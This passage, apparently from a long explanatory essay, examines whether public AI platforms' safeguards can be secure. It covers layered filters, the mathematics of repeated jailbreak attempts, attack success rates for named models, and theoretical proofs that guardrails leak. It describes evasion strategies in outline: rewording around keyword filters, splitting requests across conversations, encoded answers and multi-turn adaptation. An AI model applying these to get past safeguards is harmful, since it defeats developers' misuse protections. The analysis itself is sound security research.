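# Can the safety measures of public AI platforms be made secure, or is the design the problem?

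## What protects a public AI platform, and what would count as secure?

A public AI platform, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, lets almost anyone send requests to a large language model running on a company's computers, read the answers and try again. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and look for flaws in code, and some of those abilities are as useful to criminals as to customers. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures against misuse, including training the model to decline certain requests, placing filters around it, monitoring use and banning accounts. A guardrail is a safeguard that determines whether a request gets an answer, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its guardrails.

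Some security researchers hold that a public service can never be secure, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through. Others hold that good engineering can make getting through so difficult that it rarely happens and does little harm when it does. The argument became political in June 2026, when the US government learned of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new model, and imposed export controls that led the company to suspend the model for all users for more than two weeks (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

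### The path of a request

When a programmer pastes code into one of these services and asks why it crashes, the platform first checks the account. It can turn away a banned customer or reserve a model for vetted users, which is called tiered access. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. But an account reveals little about the person using it. When the export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it blocked access for everyone.

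The next protection is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually much smaller than the main model, that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes one such design. Fixed rules first reject requests that match known suspicious patterns. The classifier then gives each remaining request x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the request if s(x) reaches a threshold τ. The designers choose τ so that at most 3% of harmless requests score above it. These harmless requests are false positives, and the programmer's question could easily be one. Lowering τ blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off is unavoidable while the scores of the two groups overlap.

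Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company calls this a safety margin. The classifier it added in June 2026 flags routine coding and debugging more often than the earlier version did.

Platforms differ in what they show the programmer after a block. The most common response is a fixed refusal message, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages. In that test, blocking at the input made the system's responses safer but left many more requests without a real answer. Two gentler methods did better overall. One lets the request through with a cautionary instruction to the model, and the other rewrites harmful parts of the answer afterwards. Anthropic instead passes the request to a weaker model.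 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how a blocked biology request goes to Opus 5, a capable model that could give a malicious user less help in that field.

A request that clears the input classifier reaches the model, where refusal training is the next obstacle. Zico Kolter described this training in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a huge body of internet text, which he put at roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including harmful material. They then train it on more specialised examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model generalises from a few of these to harmful requests at large. Kolter thought this worked very well in normal operation, but he said developers had "just kind of plastered over" the harmful material, because the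 second stage does not erase what the model learned in the first.

Kolter demonstrated the point on ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. It refused a request, then answered it after he altered the prompt in a way he expected to work about half the time. Nobody had retrained the model between the two attempts, so it was already capable of producing that answer when it refused. Kolter said he had no idea whether the answer was correct. The demonstration shows that a refusal can be bypassed, but not that the model has expert knowledge.

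An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that also surveys how the large developers screen their traffic, describes Anthropic's version, which scores the reply token by token and halts it, even mid-sentence, as soon as the score crosses a threshold. For biological misuse, OpenAI has used two stages on the thinking models of GPT-5. A fast classifier flags messages on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. The reasoning model is more reliable, but it checks only what the classifier flags, so it can't catch what the classifier misses.

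All these filters work from the text that goes into or comes out of the model. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, object that attackers see the same text, which leaves defenders with no information advantage. They propose a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Google DeepMind already uses probes on Gemini against cyber misuse, according to *Exstill*. Khatri and colleagues' probe has 12.6 million parameters, against the model's 8 billion, and runs in under a millisecond. On three benchmarks it reached F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed harm and false positives) of 99%, 83% and 84%. However, they got the 99% after excluding that benchmark's jailbreak prompts and using only plainly worded ones, and they left robustness against attackers to future work.

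According to Quanta Magazine, text filters persist because they are cheap and easy to deploy, especially when someone finds a jailbreak after the model's release. They also have to be smaller and faster than the model they guard, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues consider that gap in computing power a weakness in itself.

The last layer is log review, which happens after the conversation has ended. Human or automated reviewers can search many conversations and accounts for patterns that no single message would reveal. They can close an account or supply new examples for the next classifier, but they can't take back an answer the user has already received.

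Anthropic calls this stacking of imperfect layers "defense in depth", and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found developers adopting it as a general strategy. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But independence is a strong assumption. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* multiplies its layers' failure rates in this way, then warns that a disguise that fools the classifier may also weaken the layers behind it. In the worst case, every request that fools the first layer also fools the others, and one harmful request in ten gets through.

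### The vocabulary of attack

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a harmless, hypothetical example. A publisher of detective novels has a chatbot that may discuss any book in the catalogue but must never name the murderer.

A wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in only one novel is a narrow jailbreak, while one that works for nearly every novel on the list is a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* treats universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk of real harm, because one discovery works for many requests. The publisher is red-teaming if it pays a few readers to look for jailbreaks before the launch. A reader who notices that the chatbot refuses questions containing the word "murderer", and asks about "the guilty party" next time, is an adaptive attacker. A defence that does well against a fixed list of old prompts may do much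 worse against such a person.

In a jailbreak the customer is the attacker, but a prompt injection can come from someone outside the conversation. For example, a customer asks the chatbot to summarise a fan's web page, where the fan has hidden a line telling any AI system to name the murderer. The chatbot treats the line as an instruction, and the customer is the victim. Some writers call both attacks prompt injection.

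Finally, the publisher might make the chatbot an open-weight model by posting its files online for anyone to download. A reader who runs it at home faces no account check, outside classifier or log review. Only the refusal training comes with the files, and the reader can retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones at less than a year, so that is roughly the longest a platform's safeguards can keep a given ability from becoming widely available.

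### Three meanings of "secure"

Researchers who attacked older AI systems seldom had to argue about what counted as a success, since an image classifier either gave the right label or didn't. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that general-purpose models have no such clear line because their output is free-form and unbounded, which has made "security" and "safety" harder to define. In the debate over public platforms, "secure" has at least three meanings.

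"Secure" can mean that no attack exists, so no wording will get the murderer's name out of the chatbot. It can mean that no attack can be found with reasonable effort. Some wording would work, but finding it takes more effort than buying the book. Or it can mean that the harm from successful attacks stays tolerable. The chatbot sometimes reveals the name, but few people mind because it is already on every fan site.

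These claims need different evidence. A single working prompt refutes the first. The second must specify how much effort an attack takes and who the attacker is, since needing a week of skilled work would stop a bored teenager but not an intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. That is a poor result by the second standard, but it isn't evidence for or against the third.

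The third requires looking outside the platform, at what an attacker could do without it. Uplift is whatever the platform adds to that. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks along these lines, from 0 to 4, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak, producing identical model behaviour, would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

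A platform can fail by one standard and pass by another. A chatbot with no dangerous abilities may be trivial to jailbreak and still be secure in the third sense. Conversely, a platform might hold off all except a handful of well-funded groups, but a single success by one of them could do intolerable damage. So evidence that a platform is hard to attack doesn't show that the harm from a successful attack would be limited, or vice versa.

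Much of the public dispute over Fable 5 comes from people holding the model to different standards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, written during the suspension, raised the possibility that officials wanted "unhackable" models, which is the first meaning of "secure". The article argued that what matters is how severe a breach is and how fast countermeasures follow, which is closer to the third. People also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have achieved one shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The company later sorted jailbreaks into grades. The lowest, "minor", covers a prompt that gets past the classifiers but obtains only something from the safety margin. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by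 the end of June in that grade, though each would count as a breach under the first meaning.

### The two positions

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan make the case against the design in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026). A language model receives its trusted commands and a stranger's text as one stream of words, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Companies can block a particular attack once they know of it, but they can't block the whole class because the supply of attacks is endless, and so "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". A drive-through clerk who is asked for a burger, fries and the contents of the cash drawer can stop and think, and can fall back on instincts, training and a manager, while a model has only the words. On a public platform, the attacker can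 also try again after every refusal, so on this view each patch only sends the attacker looking for another way in. Schneier and Raghavan are more cautious about the future, saying that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in such models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

Anthropic is the obvious representative of the engineering view, in which it has a commercial interest. The company concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, but doesn't think much follows from this, since all software has vulnerabilities and people still trust it with their banking. It argues that a defender can make each jailbreak hard to produce, set classifiers to block so broadly that most attackers who get through reach only harmless material, keep further layers behind them, and pay friendly experts to find the serious holes first. An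 attacker then has to do a lot of work to obtain one narrow behaviour, which may stop working at the next update. Anthropic admits in a footnote that the comparison with software has a weakness, because software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Many researchers would accept arguments from both camps. In May 2026, for example, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published what he presents as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (June 2026) gives the advice he draws from it, which is to keep red-teaming, keep updating the guardrails, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He gives up on the first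 meaning of "secure" and works towards the other two. He aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford, but NIST doesn't estimate that cost or what attackers can afford.

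## Why do repeated attempts favour the attacker?

A guardrail that stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests is strong protection against somebody who asks once, but it will almost certainly fail against somebody who asks thousands of times. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel concludes in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* that a serious security claim has to cover a whole campaign of attempts rather than a single prompt. Critics of public platforms go further and argue that no guardrail can survive such a campaign.

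1. Anyone can send the platform a request, see the result and try again.
2. Each attempt has some probability p, greater than zero, of getting past the guardrails.
3. Failure doesn't spoil the attacker's chances, so the next attempt is at least as likely to work as the last.
4. Attempts are cheap enough for a determined attacker to make as many as it takes.
5. One success is enough, because the platform can't take back an answer.
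6. Therefore an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed, and a public platform can't be secure.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. "Secure" here means that nobody can get past the safety measures with reasonable effort, so the argument does not establish how much harm a successful attack would do.

Vassilev's theorem, which Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) covers, concerns whether a working prompt exists. It leaves open the size of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A working prompt may exist that nobody will ever type. If p is one in a trillion trillion, it is above zero, but an attacker has almost no chance of success even after many attempts.

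### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose every attempt has the same per-attempt success rate p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, is 0.001, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If the developers improve the guardrails until p is 0.0001, the chance of success in 1,000 attempts drops to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is back at 63%. When p is small, the odds depend almost entirely on n × p, where n is the number of attempts, so the attacker can offset any reduction in p by increasing n by the same factor.

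The formula applies to many people making one attempt each as well as to one person making many. If 10,000 people each try once, with a 0.01% chance of success (p = 0.0001), there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

The other useful number is the average cost per success. Let m be the average number of attempts an attacker needs. The attacker always makes one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves them where they started. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, the average cost per success is c/p.

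If each attempt takes 30 seconds to type, an attacker working by hand would need a little over eight hours per success at p = 0.001, and about 83 hours, or two working weeks, at p = 0.0001. Automated attempts at two cents each would cost $20 per success in the first case and $200 in the second.

Critics and engineers can both appeal to this formula. Critics argue that c/p is finite whenever p is above zero, so somebody can always pay it. Engineers reply that attackers' budgets are finite too. An attacker with a budget of B can expect to get through only if B is at least about c/p, so the dispute becomes one about measured costs rather than about what is possible.

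### Some requests are much harder than others

The simple model uses the same p for every request, which is unrealistic. Suppose half the requests an attacker cares about have p = 0.001, and no wording will ever unlock the rest. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has unlocked about 32% of them. After 5,000 attempts the figure is nearly 50%, and after a million it is still only 50%.

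Measured success rates flatten in roughly this way. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. With one attack method against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, they succeeded on 66.9% of the requests within 200 attempts each and 75.2% within 1,000. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts would have succeeded on 99.6% of them. The extra 800 attempts succeeded on only a quarter of the requests that had failed in the first 200.

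Nobody can tell from such data whether the remaining requests have a p of zero or just a very small one. Feng and colleagues assume it is small and estimate how p varies across requests by fitting a curve to the results of 100 attempts at each. For the GPT-4.1-mini case, the curve predicted 74.3% success at 1,000 attempts, close to the true figure. A cruder method, which takes the success rate observed for each request as its true p, predicted 63.4%. This was too low because the method assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts never will. Over 12 such comparisons, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the fitted curve and 12.0 for the cruder method.

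They also found that one attack method could do worse than another on a single attempt and overtake it by the fifteenth. So a developer who ranks attack methods by how well they do on a single attempt may prioritise the wrong one.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains why average success tends to grow so gradually. Earlier researchers had noticed that, over a large set of requests, success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Once most requests have succeeded at least once, multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor always shrinks the share that has never succeeded by another fixed factor. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals that share when the share is small.) If GPT-4.1-mini stays on such a curve, going from 1,000 attempts to 5,000 would again succeed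 on about a quarter of the remaining requests.

This slow decline looked puzzling, because the failure rate for a single request, (1 − p)^n, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues checked jailbreaking data from Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, and found that the failure rate for individual requests did fall exponentially, and only the average across requests fell slowly.

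The average chance that a request remains unbroken falls slowly because the easy requests are broken early and the hard ones remain. Suppose the values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that a request is still unbroken after n attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the requests unbroken, and 99 attempts leave 1%. By contrast, a single request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of being unbroken after nine attempts. The requests still unbroken after n attempts are mostly those whose p is around 1/n or lower.

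Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests with a per-attempt success probability p near 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). If b is below 1, requests are concentrated near zero and the attacker's progress is slow. Llama 3 8B had no such concentration, since every request succeeded within the budget, and its average success rose faster than any power law. The same mathematics fits models' repeated attempts at maths problems, which involve no attacker.

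The average curve is a fair guide for an attacker who will accept any of a hundred harmful answers, since the easy ones come quickly. An attacker who needs one particular answer depends on the p for that request, which may be far below the average. An attacker may also need a method that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that success by this stricter measure declines as the number of attempts grows.

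### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers would like to know how likely a single attempt is to succeed before they release a model, but small probabilities are hard to measure. If testers make 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, the success rate could still be 0.3%, because a guardrail that weak would pass the test about one time in twenty. The released model may then process billions of queries a day.

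A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information out of a small test by measuring each prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test may record the same failure for a prompt with a probability of one in a hundred as for a prompt with a probability of one in a million. The few prompts with the highest probabilities tend to account for most of the danger.

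The forecast is based on how those highest values grow as the sample gets larger. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability marks the top 1% and the highest marks roughly the top 0.1%. Jones and colleagues convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot the top scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. These points should lie close to a straight line, according to extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a sample of, say, 100,000 prompts.

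The test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts per substance. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time. This is useful but imprecise, because the cost per success is c/p, so a tenfold error in p produces a tenfold error in the cost.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's forecasts of when the best prompt would work on more than half of its tries were right 75% of the time. The researchers also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably.

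The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than a popular platform receives. They also depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but not for an adaptive attacker.

### What attackers learn from failure

Feedback from failed attempts can matter more than the starting value of p. Suppose p starts at 0.0001, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise it by 1% of its current value. The attacker then needs about 460 attempts to have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10,000 for an attacker who learns nothing. After those 460 attempts, p has risen to about 0.01.

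Defenders also learn, which can defeat the argument. Suppose p starts at 0.001 and the developers halve it after every 100 attempts. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then about 18%, even with unlimited attempts. So repeated attempts guarantee eventual success only if p doesn't fall too fast, and the premise that failure leaves the attacker no worse off depends on how well the platform responds.

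The networking and security company Cisco has published a large comparison of attacks with and without feedback. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, all of them released before Fable 5. In the single-turn test, each attack consisted of one prompt and one answer, with 2,006 prompts per model. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could read each answer and adapt the next message, and there were 6,986 attacks in all. These are the success rates for seven of the models:

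| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but it failed more than twice as often in multi-turn conversations. Single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Anyone choosing a model by its single-turn score could therefore badly misjudge how well it resists a persistent attacker. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports similar results from Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models, in which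 multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times the single-turn rates.

The results for the Amazon models make it hard to attribute the difference between the columns to feedback. An attacker who is allowed several turns can always open with the best single-turn prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make an attack less likely to work. Yet attacks on all three Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 points. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different material, which may also explain part of the increase for the other models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the related problem that a higher multi-turn rate may simply reflect a larger search budget, which would be an increase in n and not evidence of learning.

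The percentages aren't failure rates for commercial products either. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a product may add, and they chose many of the prompts because they tended to work. Some successes were also fairly mild, since the content that most often got through on a single prompt was hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison, because Conley and Chang ran the same tests on the same model and changed only one setting. The multi-turn success rate fell by half with reasoning switched on, so an ordinary product decision can evidently change p a great deal.

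### Why ciphers and PINs survive

Some defences, such as encryption, can withstand repeated attempts. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, has at least 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who had guessed a trillion keys per second since the Big Bang would by now have had about one chance in 800 million of finding the right one. Cryptographers also assume that the attacker can have the system encrypt enormous numbers of chosen messages and study the results. As far as anyone knows, those results give no practical help in finding the key.

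Nobody has proved that AES is secure in this sense. Confidence in it comes partly from experience, as with guardrails, because experts have tried to break it for decades and failed. But cryptographers know exactly what they are protecting and how many possible keys there are, so they can calculate how likely blind guessing is to succeed.

A cash card, by contrast, relies entirely on a limit on n, the number of attempts. A thief guessing a random four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance per guess, the same p = 0.0001 as the improved guardrail above. With unlimited guesses, the thief could try all 10,000 PINs and be certain to find the right one. But the machine allows three tries, so the thief succeeds 0.03% of the time. Such limits are harder to enforce on a platform where people can open new accounts.

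Feedback also helps the attacker, as the PIN example shows. Suppose the machine displayed which digits were correct after each wrong guess. A thief could enter 0000, 1111 and so on, and would know the whole PIN after at most nine guesses. The chance of guessing it blind would be as low as before, but ten tries would always be enough.

So interaction alone doesn't make a platform impossible to secure. The argument that the design is the problem also depends on two other conditions. Attackers must be able to make many attempts with little money or effort, and either the chance p that an attempt succeeds must not be negligible or the platform's answers must help attackers raise it.

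### Why language models look vulnerable

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, gives several reasons to doubt that developers can make p negligible. One is that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers can't calculate the probability of getting one and often have another language model judge which answers are harmful.

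Another reason is that the attacker may type anything. In older research on image classifiers, attackers could usually alter a picture only within a set limit, such as a change of at most 8 parts in 255 to each pixel. Researchers could sometimes prove that no change within the limit would fool the classifier, but after a decade of work they have still not solved most of that much simpler problem. They have found no comparable limit for prompts, because the model should never produce certain answers, however the request is worded.

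Without a definition of harm or a limit on inputs, developers have had to rely on measures such as training against known attacks and adding classifiers. These may work well, but Rando and colleagues say that nobody can formally analyse the security they provide, and that some defences turned out weaker than the original tests had suggested. Every value of p for a guardrail is therefore an estimate based on the attacks that people have thought to try.

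A model also gives an attacker more feedback than a cash machine, which only accepts or rejects a number. The model replies in sentences, so the attacker can compare a flat refusal with a partial answer and see which attempt came closer. A fixed refusal message reveals less, though it still shows that the attempt failed. Running many attempts is also feasible. The results of Feng and colleagues, at 1,000 attempts per request across three attack methods and two models, imply that they ran around 950,000 attempts for a single paper.

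Jailbreaking is harder than guessing a PIN in one respect. The thief knows at once when the number is right, but an attacker without expertise may be unable to tell a correct technical answer from a fluent mistake. Rando and colleagues note that even human judges struggle with this if they aren't experts. If only a fraction r of the answers that get past the guardrails are useful, the cost per useful answer rises from c/p to at least c/(p × r), not counting the cost of checking the answers.

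Some researchers think that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard to specify what the model must never produce, because the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that each look innocent.

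They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but regard this mainly as progress against average attacks, with little improvement against the worst ones. An attacker will look for the prompts with the highest p. Still, their evidence shows only that nobody can currently guarantee a negligible p for a language model, not that p must always be large enough for an attacker to succeed within a practical number of attempts.

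## Is there a proof that guardrails can always be broken?

A guardrail that blocks every request is provably unbreakable, but it is useless. A theorem that all guardrails can be broken therefore needs a condition about usefulness, for example that the guardrail must let most harmless requests through.

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published several proofs that guardrails have unavoidable holes. The proofs draw on logic, computability, probability and cryptography, and some establish much more than others. Even a correct proof that some prompt can get past a guardrail doesn't show that anyone could find that prompt.

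### Gödel's theorem and the forbidden prompts

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this idea to guardrails. He calls every kind of protection a "checker", from cleaning the training data to filters and log review. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts if and only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that the checker will never accept, whatever the proof. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

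The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints a million random digits is about as long as the digits themselves. The proof uses the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because putting harmless words in front of one makes another. So the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts.

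Suppose a program searches all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some x needs more than n bits, and then prints x. This program is short, because n appears in it only once and takes about log₂ n bits to write (20 bits if n is a million), while the rest has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it finished, it would print a prompt that no program of its size can print. So it never finishes, which means the checker never accepts such a proof, even though infinitely many forbidden prompts do need more than n bits.

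The problem is the step from this result to jailbreaks. The checker can't verify that a prompt has no short description, but a guardrail can work without verifying that. The publisher's chatbot has to recognise a question about the murderer, whether or not a ten-line program could have printed it. Vassilev mentions the relevant statement, that x is an unacceptable prompt, but his proof concerns the statement that x has no short description, and he gives no argument linking the two. He even draws x from the set of prompts that the policy, by his own definition, "deems unacceptable and blocks". The program in the proof also has to pick out the forbidden prompts from all the others, so it already contains a perfect filter.

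The argument fits statistical classifiers even less well. Gödel's theorem is about reliable systems that can't settle certain questions. A classifier gives an answer for every prompt, sometimes a wrong one, and doesn't need a proof to block anything. A guardrail could instead admit only the prompts it can prove harmless. The gaps that Gödel found would then make it block some harmless prompts, but it wouldn't let any harmful ones through.

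Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The checker's size is a problem here because the program in the proof has to include the checker. A limit of a million tokens, at his average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, allows prompts of up to 32 million bits. A program only slightly longer than a prompt can always print it, so the statement is false for any n much above 32 million. The probe that Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi built is tiny for a classifier, but its 12.6 million parameters take up about 200 million bits at 16 bits each. A program containing it would be far longer than n, so the contradiction would not arise. Vassilev also allows for the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because no checker can verify a false statement, but the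 theorem requires a true one.

Published criticism of the proof is hard to find, and Help Net Security repeated the conclusion without examining the argument. The conclusion may still be right. Vassilev's informal case is more persuasive than his theorem because it rests on the ambiguity of language. A request to explain how people break bank encryption might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that reads only the words must either help the thief or turn away the other two. This argument takes usefulness into account and doesn't rely on Gödel. But it shows only that such a filter will sometimes make mistakes on ambiguous requests, not that somebody can extract whatever they like.

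### Programs, codes and answers in pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *LLM Censorship*. They describe a filter as a function that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces everything else with permitted text, such as a refusal. Their argument mainly concerns filters that judge text by its meaning, such as one that blocks instructions for committing a crime. Checking text for words on a list is easier, but it misses anything phrased differently.

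The opening argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can work out about other programs. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose, for example, that a user submits a program that searches for an odd perfect number and deletes the computer's files if it finds one. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists, though mathematicians have worked on the question for centuries. To determine whether the program will ever delete anything, a filter would have to answer that question.

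The filter could simply block the program. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that makes no errors in either direction, but a platform can still choose which errors to accept. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that judging what a program will do is still hard in practice.

Their second theorem applies to answers of limited length. Under its assumptions, a filter that judges answers by their meaning must permit either every possible answer or none.

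Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to forbid any text that its recipient could turn back into forbidden text. Suppose the filter permits an answer x and forbids an answer y. Some reversible code turns y into x. If the model can follow any code that a user describes, x might be an encoded version of y, and a user who can reverse the code learns the contents of y. The filter can't determine which codes the user has in mind, so it must forbid x as well, and the same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer.

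The proof depends mostly on that requirement. The detective chatbot would have to withhold "The library closes at nine", because a customer might have arranged for it to mean that the butler did it. A filter that also reads the customer's message could look for such an arrangement. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this theorem doesn't cover filters that combine the input and the output, though they argue that judging such instructions leads back to Rice's theorem. The model must also apply the customer's code accurately. They doubted that the models of 2023 could always do so, but expected models with tools for running programs to manage it.

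This theorem at least addresses usefulness, since the only safe filter is one that permits nothing. But "safe" here means that the filter never leaks, and a platform that can tolerate an occasional leak doesn't need a filter that catches every code.

Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to answers that are harmless on their own. A forbidden answer can often be assembled from permitted parts, and a user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where the filter has no record of the others. Even a chatbot that can give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", can reveal forbidden information, and only one restricted to a single answer reveals nothing. For example, a customer can identify the murderer from a cast list of 1,000 names in ten questions by asking each time whether the murderer is in the first half of the remaining names.

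In the extreme case, extracting a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 yes-or-no questions, which reviewers of the logs might well notice. Asking for larger parts is quicker, but the user has to know what to ask for and how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues note that someone with that knowledge may already have most of what they need. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on the case, and the theorem doesn't determine it.

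They don't conclude that platforms are hopeless. They want developers to stop expecting a better classifier to solve misuse, and to borrow from computer security, which has long managed problems it can't fully solve. Their suggestions include monitoring users and controlling what each user can access. A platform could also restrict people to an approved list of prompts and answers, which would be much safer but would turn the model into a large lookup table.

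### Models that still contain the bad behaviour

The proofs so far treat the guardrail as something that judges text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse refusal training and similar methods, which try to change the model's own behaviour. They treat the trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. If P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, then

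P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

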